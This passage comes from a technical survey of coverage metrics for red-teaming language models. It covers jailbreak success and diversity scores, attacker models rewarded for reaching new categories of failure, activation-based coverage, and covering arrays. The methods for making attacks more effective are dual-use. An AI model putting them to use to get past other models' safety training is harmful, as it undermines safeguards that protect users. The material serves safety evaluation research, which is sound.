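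### Scores that count only successful attacks

The coverage score in *Jailbreak-Zero* counts a box only if the red team got the model to fail there often enough:

Coverage = (1 / *PL*) × Σₚ Σₗ [*x*ₚₗ > *N*]

Here *P* is the number of policies, *L* is the number of languages, and *x*ₚₗ is the number of distinct successful prompts found for a policy in a language within a fixed budget. A prompt doesn't count as distinct if it shares too many pairs of neighbouring words with an earlier one. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 10,000 attempts per box and *N* = 1,000, the score is the share of boxes in which more than one attempt in ten produces a distinct successful prompt.

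A model that never failed would score 0% however thoroughly the red team searched, and so would a model that failed on 9% of attempts under every policy. The published experiments used 14 policies and were in English only. The same attack prompts covered 9 policies on Llama 3.1 (64.3%) and 11 on Qwen 2.5 (78.6%). The search was equally broad for both models, so Qwen 2.5 scored higher because it was less safe.

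*Jailbreak-Zero* also defines a diversity score:

Diversity = (1 / *PL*) × Σₚ Σₗ *n*ₚₗ

The number *n*ₚₗ is how many distinct topics a clustering program finds in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts for that box, or in all of them if there are fewer. This score depends on the model too, because it counts only topics from prompts that succeed. After Llama went through two rounds of safety training, the success rate of an unchanged attack method fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and its diversity fell from 196 topics to 165.

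The two scores can also rank attack models differently. After training for success, the attack model covered 13 of the 14 policies, with an average of 182 topics per policy. Another version, trained on examples with near-duplicates removed, covered 12 policies, with an average of 346 topics per policy. The score that counts only policies would rank the first version higher, even though it found about half as many topics per policy.

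Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, measure variety without listing topics first. They turn each successful prompt and the model's response into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The embeddings come from Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content, because its lists reflect the topic more than the wording. The topic diversity of one successful attack *a* is

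*D*(*a*) = 1 − (1 / *k*) × Σ cos(*a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over the *k* successful attacks *b* whose embeddings are closest to that of *a*. The cosine, cos(*a*, *b*), is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. An attack surrounded by others on the same topic therefore scores close to zero, even if the wording differs.

To combine variety with success, Ding and colleagues add up *D* over the successful attacks, divide by the number of all attempts, and multiply by 100. The result equals the attack success rate, as a percentage, multiplied by the average topic diversity. Their results for GPT-4o, rounded, include these four attackers:

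| Attacker | Attack success rate | Average topic diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.136 | 3.23 |
| RedTopic, given only broad topics to start from | 6.7% | 0.283 | 1.89 |
| RedTopic, without its reward for staying close to a realistic context | 61.8% | 0.028 | 1.72 |
| CALM, an earlier method | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.88 |

CALM succeeds most often, but its prompts are mostly about assassins, which explains its low combined score. The attackers in the two middle rows get similar combined scores, one by covering varied topics but rarely succeeding, and the other by succeeding often on a few topics.

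If attacks succeed twice as often on a weaker model and the average diversity stays the same, the combined score also doubles. Ding and colleagues found that the score was about 35% higher for the open models they tested than for the commercial ones, and they took this as a sign that the open models were more vulnerable. This comparison is reasonable when the attack methods are the same.

With *k* fixed, average diversity tends to fall as the number of successful attacks grows, because each attack has closer neighbours. Methods that succeed often may therefore look less varied partly because they have more successes. Comparing equal-sized samples of successful attacks would remove this effect. Reporting attempts and failures separately for each box, as the engineers' maps do, would also help, because fixing the model would then lower the failure rate without changing the coverage grade.

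### Rewarding an attacker for new boxes

Attackers tend to repeat what works, so two students at Stanford University tried rewarding them for reaching new boxes. For a course project, they trained a language model to attack Llama 3.1 8B in conversations of three turns, using the same 10 × 10 grid as Samvelyan and colleagues. The attacker earned a reward for each success and, in most runs, a bonus for its first success in a box. They then tested each trained attacker in 500 new conversations.

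Without the bonus, the attacker succeeded 91.4% of the time and reached 24 boxes. With the largest bonus, it reached 28 boxes, but its success rate fell to 76.4%. Intermediate bonuses had no consistent effect. With one of them, the attacker succeeded 91.6% of the time, but 85.8% of its successes were in two boxes.

The students then added a penalty for returning to a box where most of the recent attacks had succeeded. With one setting, the attacker reached 32 boxes, the widest spread in the project, with a success rate of 85.6%. With two larger penalties, its success rate was below 2%. The students trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

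The attackers succeeded in more boxes during training than they could reach once training was finished. The attacker without a bonus succeeded in 35 boxes during training, but when the students tested its final version, it succeeded in only 24, which may not all have been among the original 35. An attacker can lose methods that worked earlier as it learns. A red team that wants credit for all 35 boxes therefore has to keep the prompts from training, because the finished attacker may not be able to produce them again.

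## Coverage in embeddings and activations

A grid can only show gaps in the attributes that someone thought to list. Other measures avoid the list by turning each prompt into a vector, a long row of numbers. The numbers can come from an embedding model, like the one Ding and colleagues used to compare successful attacks, or from the activations of the model under test. Coverage then depends on where the test prompts' vectors lie.

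### Distance to the nearest test

Suppose the red team has a sample of prompts that its tests should represent, such as 1,000 real messages to the assistant. The facility-location score finds the most similar test for each of these target prompts and adds up the similarities:

*F*(*S*) = Σₜ maxₛ sim(*t*, *s*)

Here *t* runs over the target prompts and *s* over the tests in the suite *S*. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Dividing by the number of target prompts gives the average similarity between a target prompt and its nearest test.

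Adding a test never lowers this score, and adding a near-copy of an existing test barely raises it. If a team has more candidate prompts than it can run, it can build its suite greedily, each time adding the prompt that raises the score most. If no similarity is negative, a standard theorem guarantees that the result scores at least 63% as high as the best possible suite of the same size.

Measures of spread use only the tests. A common one is the average distance between pairs of tests, where distance is one minus similarity. The two kinds of measure can rank two test suites in opposite order. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 messages are about fraud, 200 about privacy, 90 about self-harm and 10 about weapons. Prompts on the same topic have a similarity of 0.9, and prompts on different topics have a similarity of 0.2. One suite has two tests on fraud, one on privacy and one on self-harm. The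 other has one test on weapons and three strings of random characters, which have a similarity of 0.1 to everything else.

| Suite | Average similarity to the nearest test | Average distance between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, fraud, privacy, self-harm | 0.893 | 0.683 |
| Weapons and three random strings | 0.207 | 0.900 |

The second suite is more spread out, although three of its four tests resemble nothing that users write.

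The facility-location score drops only slightly when a suite misses a rare topic. The first suite has no test on weapons, but adding one would raise its average only from 0.893 to 0.900 because so few of the target prompts are about weapons. A team can give rare but dangerous prompts more weight, or report the average for each topic separately.

The embedding also has to separate prompts that the assistant treats differently. The two nurses' messages from earlier, one harmless and the other useful to a fraudster, would probably get similar vectors, so testing the first would seem to cover the second. The embedding is also the same whichever assistant the team tests, so the coverage score can't reflect a particular assistant's weaknesses.

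### Counting active neurons

A model's activations are the numbers its neurons produce as it processes a prompt. They are specific to the model, but reading them requires access to its internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 for image classifiers and similar networks, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. K-multisection coverage is a finer measure. Testers record each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divide that range into *k* sections, and calculate the share of all neurons' sections that the tests reach. Suppose a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and three tests give activations of 0.5, 0.7 and 6.2. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 5 counts the neuron as covered, but with *k* = 10 the tests have reached only two of its ten sections.

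In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) measured neuron coverage in four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They looked at the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Adding 500 paraphrases to 1,500 ordinary queries raised coverage there by an average of 3.16%, compared with 15.23% for 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The researchers ruled out k-multisection coverage because finding every neuron's range on the full training data would take too long. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

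However, jailbreaks differ from ordinary queries in much more than their effect on safety. They also raised coverage in the two models that had no safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' unusual templates may be part of the reason. Another of their measures, which counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons, grew by about 33% whether the added queries were paraphrases or jailbreaks. Adding 500 queries to the original 1,500 also increased the number of queries by a third, so this measure mostly reflected how many queries there were.

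In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new text from the effect of errors. They made small edits to 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly. Some edits made the model's answer wrong and others left it right. In one example, a model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer correct, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

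Both kinds of edit raised coverage by almost the same amount. In GPT-2-type and Llama-type models, k-multisection coverage with *k* = 100 rose by 3.8 percentage points with the harmless edits and 4.2 with the harmful ones. Across the measures, the harmful edits added about 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. Some measures were already at their maximum. For example, with a low threshold, the original texts had activated every neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google.

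Neuron measures were better at detecting repetition. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with suites made from a small sample of them, padded with slight rewordings. The measures ranked the suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on tasks where the model writes text. A team could use them to check whether most of its 2,000 prompts are variations on a few. However, the models in this study are old and have at most about seven billion parameters.

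### Coverage of safety-related directions

Most of what happens inside a language model has nothing to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore try to measure coverage only along directions that matter for harmful requests. The method has four steps:

1. Choose 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of a benchmark, and record the model's activations for them in four middle layers. These are the calibration prompts.
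2. In each layer, subtract the average activation and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Keep the top 64 directions.
3. Score every test prompt on every direction.
4. Calculate six coverage criteria from the scores, and average each one over the four layers.

The score of prompt *x* on direction *j* is

*fⱼ*(*x*) = *vⱼ* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

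where *h*(*x*) is the prompt's activation vector, *μ* is the average over the calibration prompts, and *vⱼ* is the direction. A large score means that the prompt lies far from the average harmful prompt along that direction. With the default settings, the six criteria are:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions on which some test scores above 5 |
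| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for some test |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of score ranges reached, with ten ranges per direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 clusters of calibration prompts that have a test assigned to them |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of the 2,016 pairs of directions on which a single test scores above 2.5 for both |
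| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of clusters with an assigned test more than 8 units from the centre |

The first three metrics cover each direction separately, and the other three cover combinations of directions. Feature intensity coverage is k-multisection coverage applied to 64 directions instead of the model's many neurons, so it takes much less compute.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on three open models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about seven billion parameters. They added prompts of different kinds to suites from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and averaged the percentage changes over the six criteria. They did the same for five neuron measures:

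| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +11.0% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +6.7% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +2.7% | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +17.9% | +9.6% | +12.9% |

A team could double its neuron-pattern count by adding harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, but this would hardly change its RACC score. The neuron measures vary widely around their average, however. Plain neuron coverage, which cannot exceed 100%, started at 99% on SorryBench and rose by only 0.56% with the harmless prompts. Measures that count patterns or clusters have no such limit, and they rose by 30% to 41%.

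The evidence that RACC responds more to jailbreaks than to ordinary harmful prompts is much weaker. Three of the paper's tables report results for Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings. In all three, jailbreaks raised the combined score more than ordinary harmful prompts did, but the margins were 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings of the three single-direction criteria on Vicuna, jailbreaks added less than ordinary harmful prompts in 21 of 24 comparisons, although their text describes the opposite pattern.

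The directions may also reflect a prompt's topic more than its intent. Principal component analysis of harmful prompts finds how those prompts differ from one another, which may not be how they differ from harmless ones. In one of the suites, the prompt that added most to pairwise coverage was a question that most people would consider harmless: "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It scored above 2.5 on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total.

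A RACC score rises with the variety of topics. Among suites of 100 prompts, those that spanned ten categories of harm scored 52% higher than those that spanned two. But the calibration prompts determine which topics count. When Wei and colleagues calibrated on two categories and tested on two others, the score was 25% lower than when the categories matched. The score can therefore help a team check whether it has tested a chosen set of harms, but prompts that explore a harm missing from the calibration set may add little. Choosing the calibration prompts thus involves much the same judgement as choosing attributes.

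### Cutting hidden variables into bins

Another approach learns a short description of each input and treats it like a list of attributes. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards independent normal distributions (bell curves).

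*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) uses these variables to define manifold combination coverage. It divides each variable's range into *k* sections of equal probability and counts the share of all combinations of sections that contain at least one test. With three sections, the cuts fall at about −0.43 and 0.43, so a value of −1.2 is in the low section and 0.1 is in the middle one.

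They tried this on images of handwritten digits, dividing each of eight variables into three sections, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Images of a single digit covered between 14% and 30% of the combinations, and images of all ten covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73.4% for any single digit and 73.5% for all ten, so it hardly distinguished a single-digit test suite from a complete one.

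The missing 16.4% shows a problem with the denominator. The full set had 280,000 images, or about 43 for each combination, so if all the combinations were equally common, practically none would be empty. Some combinations must be much rarer than the method assumes, and some may not correspond to any digit. Nobody can write rules to exclude the impossible ones, because the hidden variables have no names, but a Bayesian network could model how the variables depend on one another. Byun and Rayadurgam also say that their choice of eight variables and three sections was arbitrary.

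The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Input Distribution Coverage, a later measure, avoids this by using t-way coverage, which considers only a few variables at a time. The measure also runs a detector first and discards any test that does not resemble the autoencoder's training data, as *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes.

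The filter is necessary because the encoder gives every input a position, even one that its variables don't meaningfully describe, so random noise could otherwise fill empty bins. But red teams often succeed with prompts that look unlike ordinary text, such as the symbol-disguised prompts in the running example. An autoencoder trained on normal user messages might lead the team to discard those tests. The team could add past attacks to the training data, but new kinds of attack would still fall outside it. Both measures also come from work on images, where small changes to the latent variables tend to produce recognisable variations. In text, though, changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

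### Do the scores track failures?

If a coverage score is a good guide to failures, choosing tests that raise it should find more failures. Wei and colleagues tried this with a pool of jailbreak attempts, 70% of which were unsuccessful. They sorted the attempts into batches and ranked the batches by how much each would add to coverage. The top half ranked by RACC contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 in the top half ranked by the neuron measures. It also covered slightly more categories, about 37 or 38 compared with 33.

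In a second trial, half of a pool consisted of paraphrases and harmless prompts. On SorryBench, the half of the pool that RACC ranked highest contained 70% of the useful prompts, while the half that the neuron measures ranked highest contained 25%. Random selection would have found about 50%, so the neuron measures did worse than chance. The trial favoured RACC because the calibration prompts came from the same benchmarks as the pools. Running RACC on a commercial model requires access to its activations, and the largest model in the paper has 13 billion parameters.

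Ren and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide a program that generates new test inputs. The program produced slightly more inputs that caused errors, though the paper gives the gain as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. A gain of that size may not justify recording activations throughout the search.

The most direct test of whether coverage predicts failures was done on image classifiers. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues grouped the images that a classifier got wrong into clusters with similar features, and treated each cluster as one fault. A test set's fault detection rate is the share of these clusters that it includes at least one image from. For each classifier, they drew many subsets of the training images, calculated each subset's coverage and fault detection rate, and fitted a curve relating the two. They then used the curve to predict the fault detection rate of new test sets.

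For Input Distribution Coverage, the predictions explained at least 90% of the variation in the actual rates (R² ≥ 0.90). But the typical error was 0.18, so a test set with a predicted rate of 70% might easily find only half of the faults, or nearly all of them. The curves also differed widely between classifiers, and most were far from linear. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that a raw coverage score can't substitute for the fault detection rate. Coverage of 60% might correspond to most of the faults in one model and few in another.

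Some of the agreement probably comes from size alone. The researchers varied the size of their subsets until the fault detection rates ranged from almost none to almost all, and a larger subset will usually have higher coverage and detect more faults. Comparing test sets of equal size would show whether coverage adds any information beyond the number of tests. Fitting such a curve for an assistant would also require a large collection of known failures, and a red team may have found only a handful.

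## Testing every combination of a few attributes

The running example has more than a million cells but only 720 pairs of values, such as Swahili with a hostile tone. Each prompt has ten values and therefore contains 45 of these pairs, so a fairly small suite can include them all. In combinatorial testing, testers try to include every combination of values for any two, three or four attributes, rather than every cell. They hope that most failures depend on no more attributes than that.

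T-way coverage measures how far they have got. With *k* attributes of *v* values each,

t-way coverage = distinct *t*-way value combinations in the suite / (C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ)

Here C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* attributes out of *k*, and each choice has *v*ᵗ combinations of values. The formula gives the share of single values that occur in the suite when *t* is 1, and the share of cells that occur in it when *t* equals *k*. A covering array is a suite with *t*-way coverage of 100%, and *t* is its strength.

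Suppose there are three yes/no attributes, with yes written as 1 and no as 0, and the suite consists of the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110. Every pair of attributes takes all four combinations of values (00, 01, 10 and 11) across these tests. The suite therefore covers all 12 pairs of values, but only four of the eight triples. If the system fails only on 111, these tests will not reveal the failure.

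Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has developed many of these methods. Their paper *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021) gives an example of partial coverage. With four yes/no attributes, the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. Coverage is uneven, since the suite has all four combinations for two of the six attribute pairs, but only two of the four for the second and third attributes. The paper therefore also reports the lowest coverage of any attribute pair (here 50%) and the share of attribute pairs that are complete (a third). The five tests 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 would have covered all 24 pairs of values.

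A covering array of strength *t* is guaranteed to include at least one failing test if some combination of at most *t* listed values makes the system fail every time. The guarantee doesn't hold if the failure needs more than *t* values, depends on an attribute that nobody listed, or happens only some of the time.

### Building a covering array

A greedy program builds an array by repeatedly adding the test that contains the most missing combinations. With three yes/no attributes, it might start with 000. Both 011 and 111 would then add three new pairs. If the program picks 011, it can finish with four tests. If it picks 111, six pairs remain and no single test contains more than two of them, so it ends up with five or six tests. Because the choice between tied tests can change the array's size, it makes sense to run the program several times and keep the smallest array.

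Comparing every possible test at every step is slow with a million cells, so programs usually fill in each new test one attribute at a time. Another common method, IPOG, starts with an array for the first *t* attributes and adds the others one by one. Each time, it gives every existing row a value for the new attribute, then adds tests for any combinations still missing.

A short calculation limits how large a greedy array can get. A random test contains any given *t*-way combination with probability 1/*v*ᵗ, so on average it contains that share of the missing combinations. The best available test must do at least as well as the average. If *M* combinations are missing at the start, the number still missing after *N* tests is therefore at most

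*M* × (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ

Once this falls below one, nothing is missing. This takes roughly *v*ᵗ × ln *M* tests.

For pairs in the running example, *M* is 720 and the limit is 102 tests. An array needs at least 16 tests, because topic and language have 16 combinations and each test contains only one. Sometimes the minimum is achievable. For the earlier example with three operating systems and three browsers, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives an array that covers every valid pair using nine of the 34 valid cells.

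Strength has the largest effect on array size. In the running example, each extra attribute in the combinations multiplies the minimum number of tests by four, from 16 for pairs to 64 for triples. The number of values per attribute matters more at higher strengths. If every attribute had five values instead of four, the minimum would rise from 16 to 25 for pairs, and from 256 to 625 for combinations of four.

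The number of attributes matters much less, because it only affects the logarithm. Going from ten attributes to twenty raises the greedy limit for pairs from 102 tests to 125, while the number of cells grows from a million to more than a trillion. With yes/no attributes, six tests can cover every pair for ten attributes, and ten tests can do the same for 126 attributes. A team that only wants to cover small combinations can therefore add attributes without needing many more tests.

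### What 2,000 random prompts cover

Suppose the red team picks each attribute's value at random, with equal probabilities. A particular *t*-way combination is then missing from all 2,000 prompts with probability (1 − 1/4ᵗ)²⁰⁰⁰, and subtracting this from one gives the expected coverage:

| Attributes combined | Value combinations | Expected coverage, 2,000 random tests | Minimum size of an array | Most tests a greedy array needs |
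|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 100% | 16 | 102 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 100% | 64 | 569 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 99.96% | 256 | 2,783 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 86% | 1,024 | about 12,800 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 39% | 4,096 | about 56,000 |
| 10 (full cells) | 1,048,576 | 0.19% | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

A coverage figure means little unless the team also reports *t*, because the same suite can have nearly complete coverage at one value of *t* and almost none at another.

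The table also shows that random selection misses only about 21 of the 53,760 four-way combinations, and the team could write a few extra prompts for those. For six-way combinations, a suite of 2,000 prompts can cover at most 49%, because each choice of six attributes has 4,096 combinations and each prompt contains only one of them. Even a perfect design would cover only about ten percentage points more than random selection. Covering arrays are most useful when each test takes a lot of time or money, for instance if a person has to write each prompt or read each answer.

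These figures hold only if all values are equally likely. If four particular values each occur independently in 10% of prompts, their combination occurs in one prompt in 10,000, and a suite of 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including it. Test suites written by people can be uneven. Kuhn and colleagues cite an analysis of tests that engineers wrote by hand for Bombardier Transportation, a train manufacturer. On average, the tests covered 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples, 40.2% of four-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations. A NASA spacecraft project had nearly 7,500 tests and still missed some pairs.

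As with cells, a combination counts as covered once it appears in a single prompt. Each four-way combination appears in about eight of the 2,000 random prompts. If the assistant fails on a tenth of the prompts that contain a given combination, the suite has a 46% chance of showing no failures for that combination. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also found that a prompt with no failures in five tries can still fail when sampled more often.

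### How many attributes a failure needs

The case for testing small combinations comes from conventional software. Researchers at NIST analysed fault reports from several projects and counted how many settings each fault depended on. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study found that combinations of six were enough to reveal nearly all faults. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* reports that combinations of two to four reveal more than 90%. It adds that some faults depend on larger combinations, so testers typically use covering arrays to supplement other methods, such as uniform random testing.

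This pattern makes sense for ordinary programs because few of the explicit conditions programmers write involve more than two or three settings at once. For example, a program might crash only when the disk is full and the user prints a file. However, the data include only faults that somebody noticed and reported. Faults that require many settings at once are harder to find, so there may be more of them than the reports suggest.

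A language model has no written conditions for its answers. Every part of a prompt can affect the answer a little, and an unsafe answer may become likely only when several weak influences add up. The same combination may also fail once and pass the next time, so testing it once may be inadequate, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* acknowledges. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial methods for deep learning have aimed at varied test inputs and have not modelled how combinations affect behaviour. The NIST percentages give little reason to assume that testing pairs or triples is enough for language models, so experiments on these models are needed to find out.

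In an early example, *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 subgroups. Its method, PromptAttack, used a 3-way covering array to select 1,230 of them (6.6%), and an image generator drew 16 pictures for each. The researchers then looked for subgroups that classifiers consistently got wrong.

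They found that the classifiers often misclassified small orange minivans, seen from behind in a snowy forest, as snowploughs. VGG16 made this mistake on 25% of the pictures and ConvNeXt-B on 1%. The image generator was probably not at fault, since ConvNeXt-B correctly identified the minivans in the same pictures. The researchers also collected 16 matching real photographs, and the models classified between six and eight of them as snowploughs.

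No single attribute explains this error. A third classifier, ViT-B/16, labelled 3% of rear-view minivans as snowploughs when the researchers changed only the weather, making it snowy, and none when they changed the size, colour or background alone. Changing all four together raised the rate to 30%. The researchers had to include at least three attributes to account for most of the snowplough errors in an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in results among attributes and their combinations.

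A 3-way array was therefore a reasonable choice, but it does not guarantee a test of any particular set of five values. The snowplough subgroup is the worst of the 1,230 that the researchers tried, and there may be a worse one among the other 17,490. Their results also depend on how well the pictures matched the requested attributes. In a separate check with 100 subgroups of cars, an automatic classifier assigned about 89% of the pictures to the intended subgroup. With a prompt for just a car, some subgroups hardly ever appeared among 40,000 pictures.

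### Covering arrays against other ways of choosing tests

If a covering array improves testing, it should find more failures than random selection with the same budget. Sorokin and colleagues compared four ways of testing language models: covering arrays, random selection, ASTRAL's grid, and their own search program, STELLAR.

STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations of attributes. A language model writes a prompt for each, and a judge model scores how safe the answers are. The program favours the combinations that drew the least safe answers, swaps values between them, changes a few values at random and tests the results. This steers the tests towards failures, whereas a covering array is designed to spread them evenly.

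Each method had two hours to attack each of six models, and the researchers averaged the results of six runs. STELLAR found the most failures on every model. Its failure rate ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, and was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative. A 4-way covering array did about as well as random selection, and the researchers concluded that guiding tests by coverage had limited benefit.

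That result is less surprising given that each run had about 1,000 tests. With five values per attribute, 1,000 random tests would cover 99.97% of triples and about 80% of four-way combinations, so a 4-way array can add little unless many failures need exactly four attributes. The comparison also favours STELLAR somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during the search and also decided afterwards which ones were failures. The search could therefore find more apparent failures by exploiting GPT-4o-mini's scoring mistakes.

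The researchers also grouped all the failures by similarity and calculated what share of the groups each method had reached:

| Model under test | STELLAR | 4-way array | Random | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 79% | 89% | 89% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen | 86% | 91% | 91% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

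On four of the six models, the array and random selection found fewer failures than STELLAR but more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues discount this because those models fail so easily that almost any method will find variety. They may be right, but a team testing a weak model could still learn more about the range of its failures from an even spread of tests. On the model that failed least often, STELLAR reached slightly more failure groups. The gap was wider in a venue-recommendation task, where STELLAR reached 96% of the failure groups on GPT-5-Chat and the array reached 88%.

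Wan and Wang (2026) tested every combination in *M3-Test*, so they could measure what covering arrays miss. They took 1,500 questions about images and degraded both the image and the question text. They used five image problems, such as blur, and five kinds of text error, such as letters replaced by neighbouring keys on a keyboard, each at four strengths. This gave 20 damaged versions of each image and 20 of each question, which made 400 image-and-text pairs for each original question. Four vision-language models with up to eight billion parameters gave 2.6 million answers.

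The models failed many questions only when both the image and the text had errors. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the clean version and under all 40 single changes, but it failed 28.7% of them in at least one version that combined an image error with a text error. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8% of 658 questions. Only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the answers to these combined versions were wrong. An average over all answers would therefore make the models look robust, although each failed about a quarter of these questions under some combination of errors.

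Testing only the most severe combinations missed many failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed in some other version. Testing all 100 combinations in which the image and text changes had equal strength reduced these figures to about 8% and 7%.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. For the covering arrays, they treated the type and strength of each change as separate attributes, making four in total. The smallest array that covers all pairs has 25 tests, because there are 5 × 5 pairings of an image problem with a text error. If they had used only two attributes, the exact image version and the exact text version, covering all pairs would have required all 400 tests. A claim of full pairwise coverage therefore depends on how the testers defined the attributes.

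The table shows the share of vulnerable questions for which 25 tests found a failure:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Here the covering arrays beat random selection. A random set of 25 tests covers only about 16 of the 25 pairings of an image problem with a text error, so a systematic design has more room to improve on random selection than it did with STELLAR's 1,000 tests. But testing the strongest changes first worked better than even the best of the 64 arrays. The failures depended on particular combinations of all four attributes, and strong changes were more likely to cause them.

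Results from other models helped most, but collecting them from scratch would take between 327,000 and 420,000 queries, so this approach mainly suits teams that have already tested earlier models thoroughly. Wan and Wang also checked whether the failures were real. When they reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% failed again, and fewer than 1% of the matching passes turned into failures. A manual review of 71 failures confirmed 57 as valid. The models are small and the changes are accidental damage, so the percentages may not apply to deliberate attacks on a large assistant.

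### Comparing two sets of prompts

Coverage of all possible combinations treats those that nobody will ever use as equal to common ones. NIST's difference measures avoid this by comparing two datasets with each other. If *A* and *B* are the sets of *t*-way combinations that occur in two datasets, then

difference = (combinations in *A* that are missing from *B*) / (combinations in *A*)

For a red team, *A* could come from users' messages and *B* from the test suite. If the messages contain 600 of the 720 pairs and the suite includes 570 of those, the difference is 30/600, or 5%. The team can then write prompts for the 30 missing pairs. Swapping *A* and *B* gives the share of the suite's pairs that never occur in the messages, which may be different.

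Kuhn illustrates the measure in *Assured Autonomy* with models trained to tell whether a satellite image contains an aeroplane. One dataset had 21,151 images from Southern California and the other had 10,849 from Northern California. Both were described by 12 features, each with three ranges of values. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did no worse on the southern images.

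The difference measure offers an explanation. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern model's training data, while only 2% of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern model's. The smaller set worked better for training because it contained more of the combinations that the model would be tested on. This is only one pair of datasets, and the explanation came after the result, so it doesn't establish that the measure can predict a drop in performance.

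The same calculation can help locate the cause of a failure. Testers list the combinations in failing tests and remove any that also occur in passing tests. If the system is deterministic, such a combination cannot be sufficient to cause the failure. Testers then run new tests to narrow down the remaining combinations. If a pair causes failures, any triple that contains it will too, so Kuhn and colleagues keep only the smallest combinations.

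Finding which combinations cause failures is harder with language models because the same combination may pass in one test and fail in another. Kuhn and colleagues therefore use a threshold, treating a combination as a suspect if it is several times more frequent in failures than in passes. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) later developed this idea into combination frequency differencing, which compares how often each combination occurs in two datasets, not only whether it occurs.

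Suppose 100 of the 2,000 prompts fail. Swahili is paired with a story in 30 of the 100 failures (30%) and 95 of the 1,900 passes (5%), so the pair is six times as common among the failures. Checking only whether the pair occurs in each group would miss this difference, because it occurs in both. Comparing frequencies between a suite and users' messages would likewise reveal a pair that the suite includes once but users send every day.

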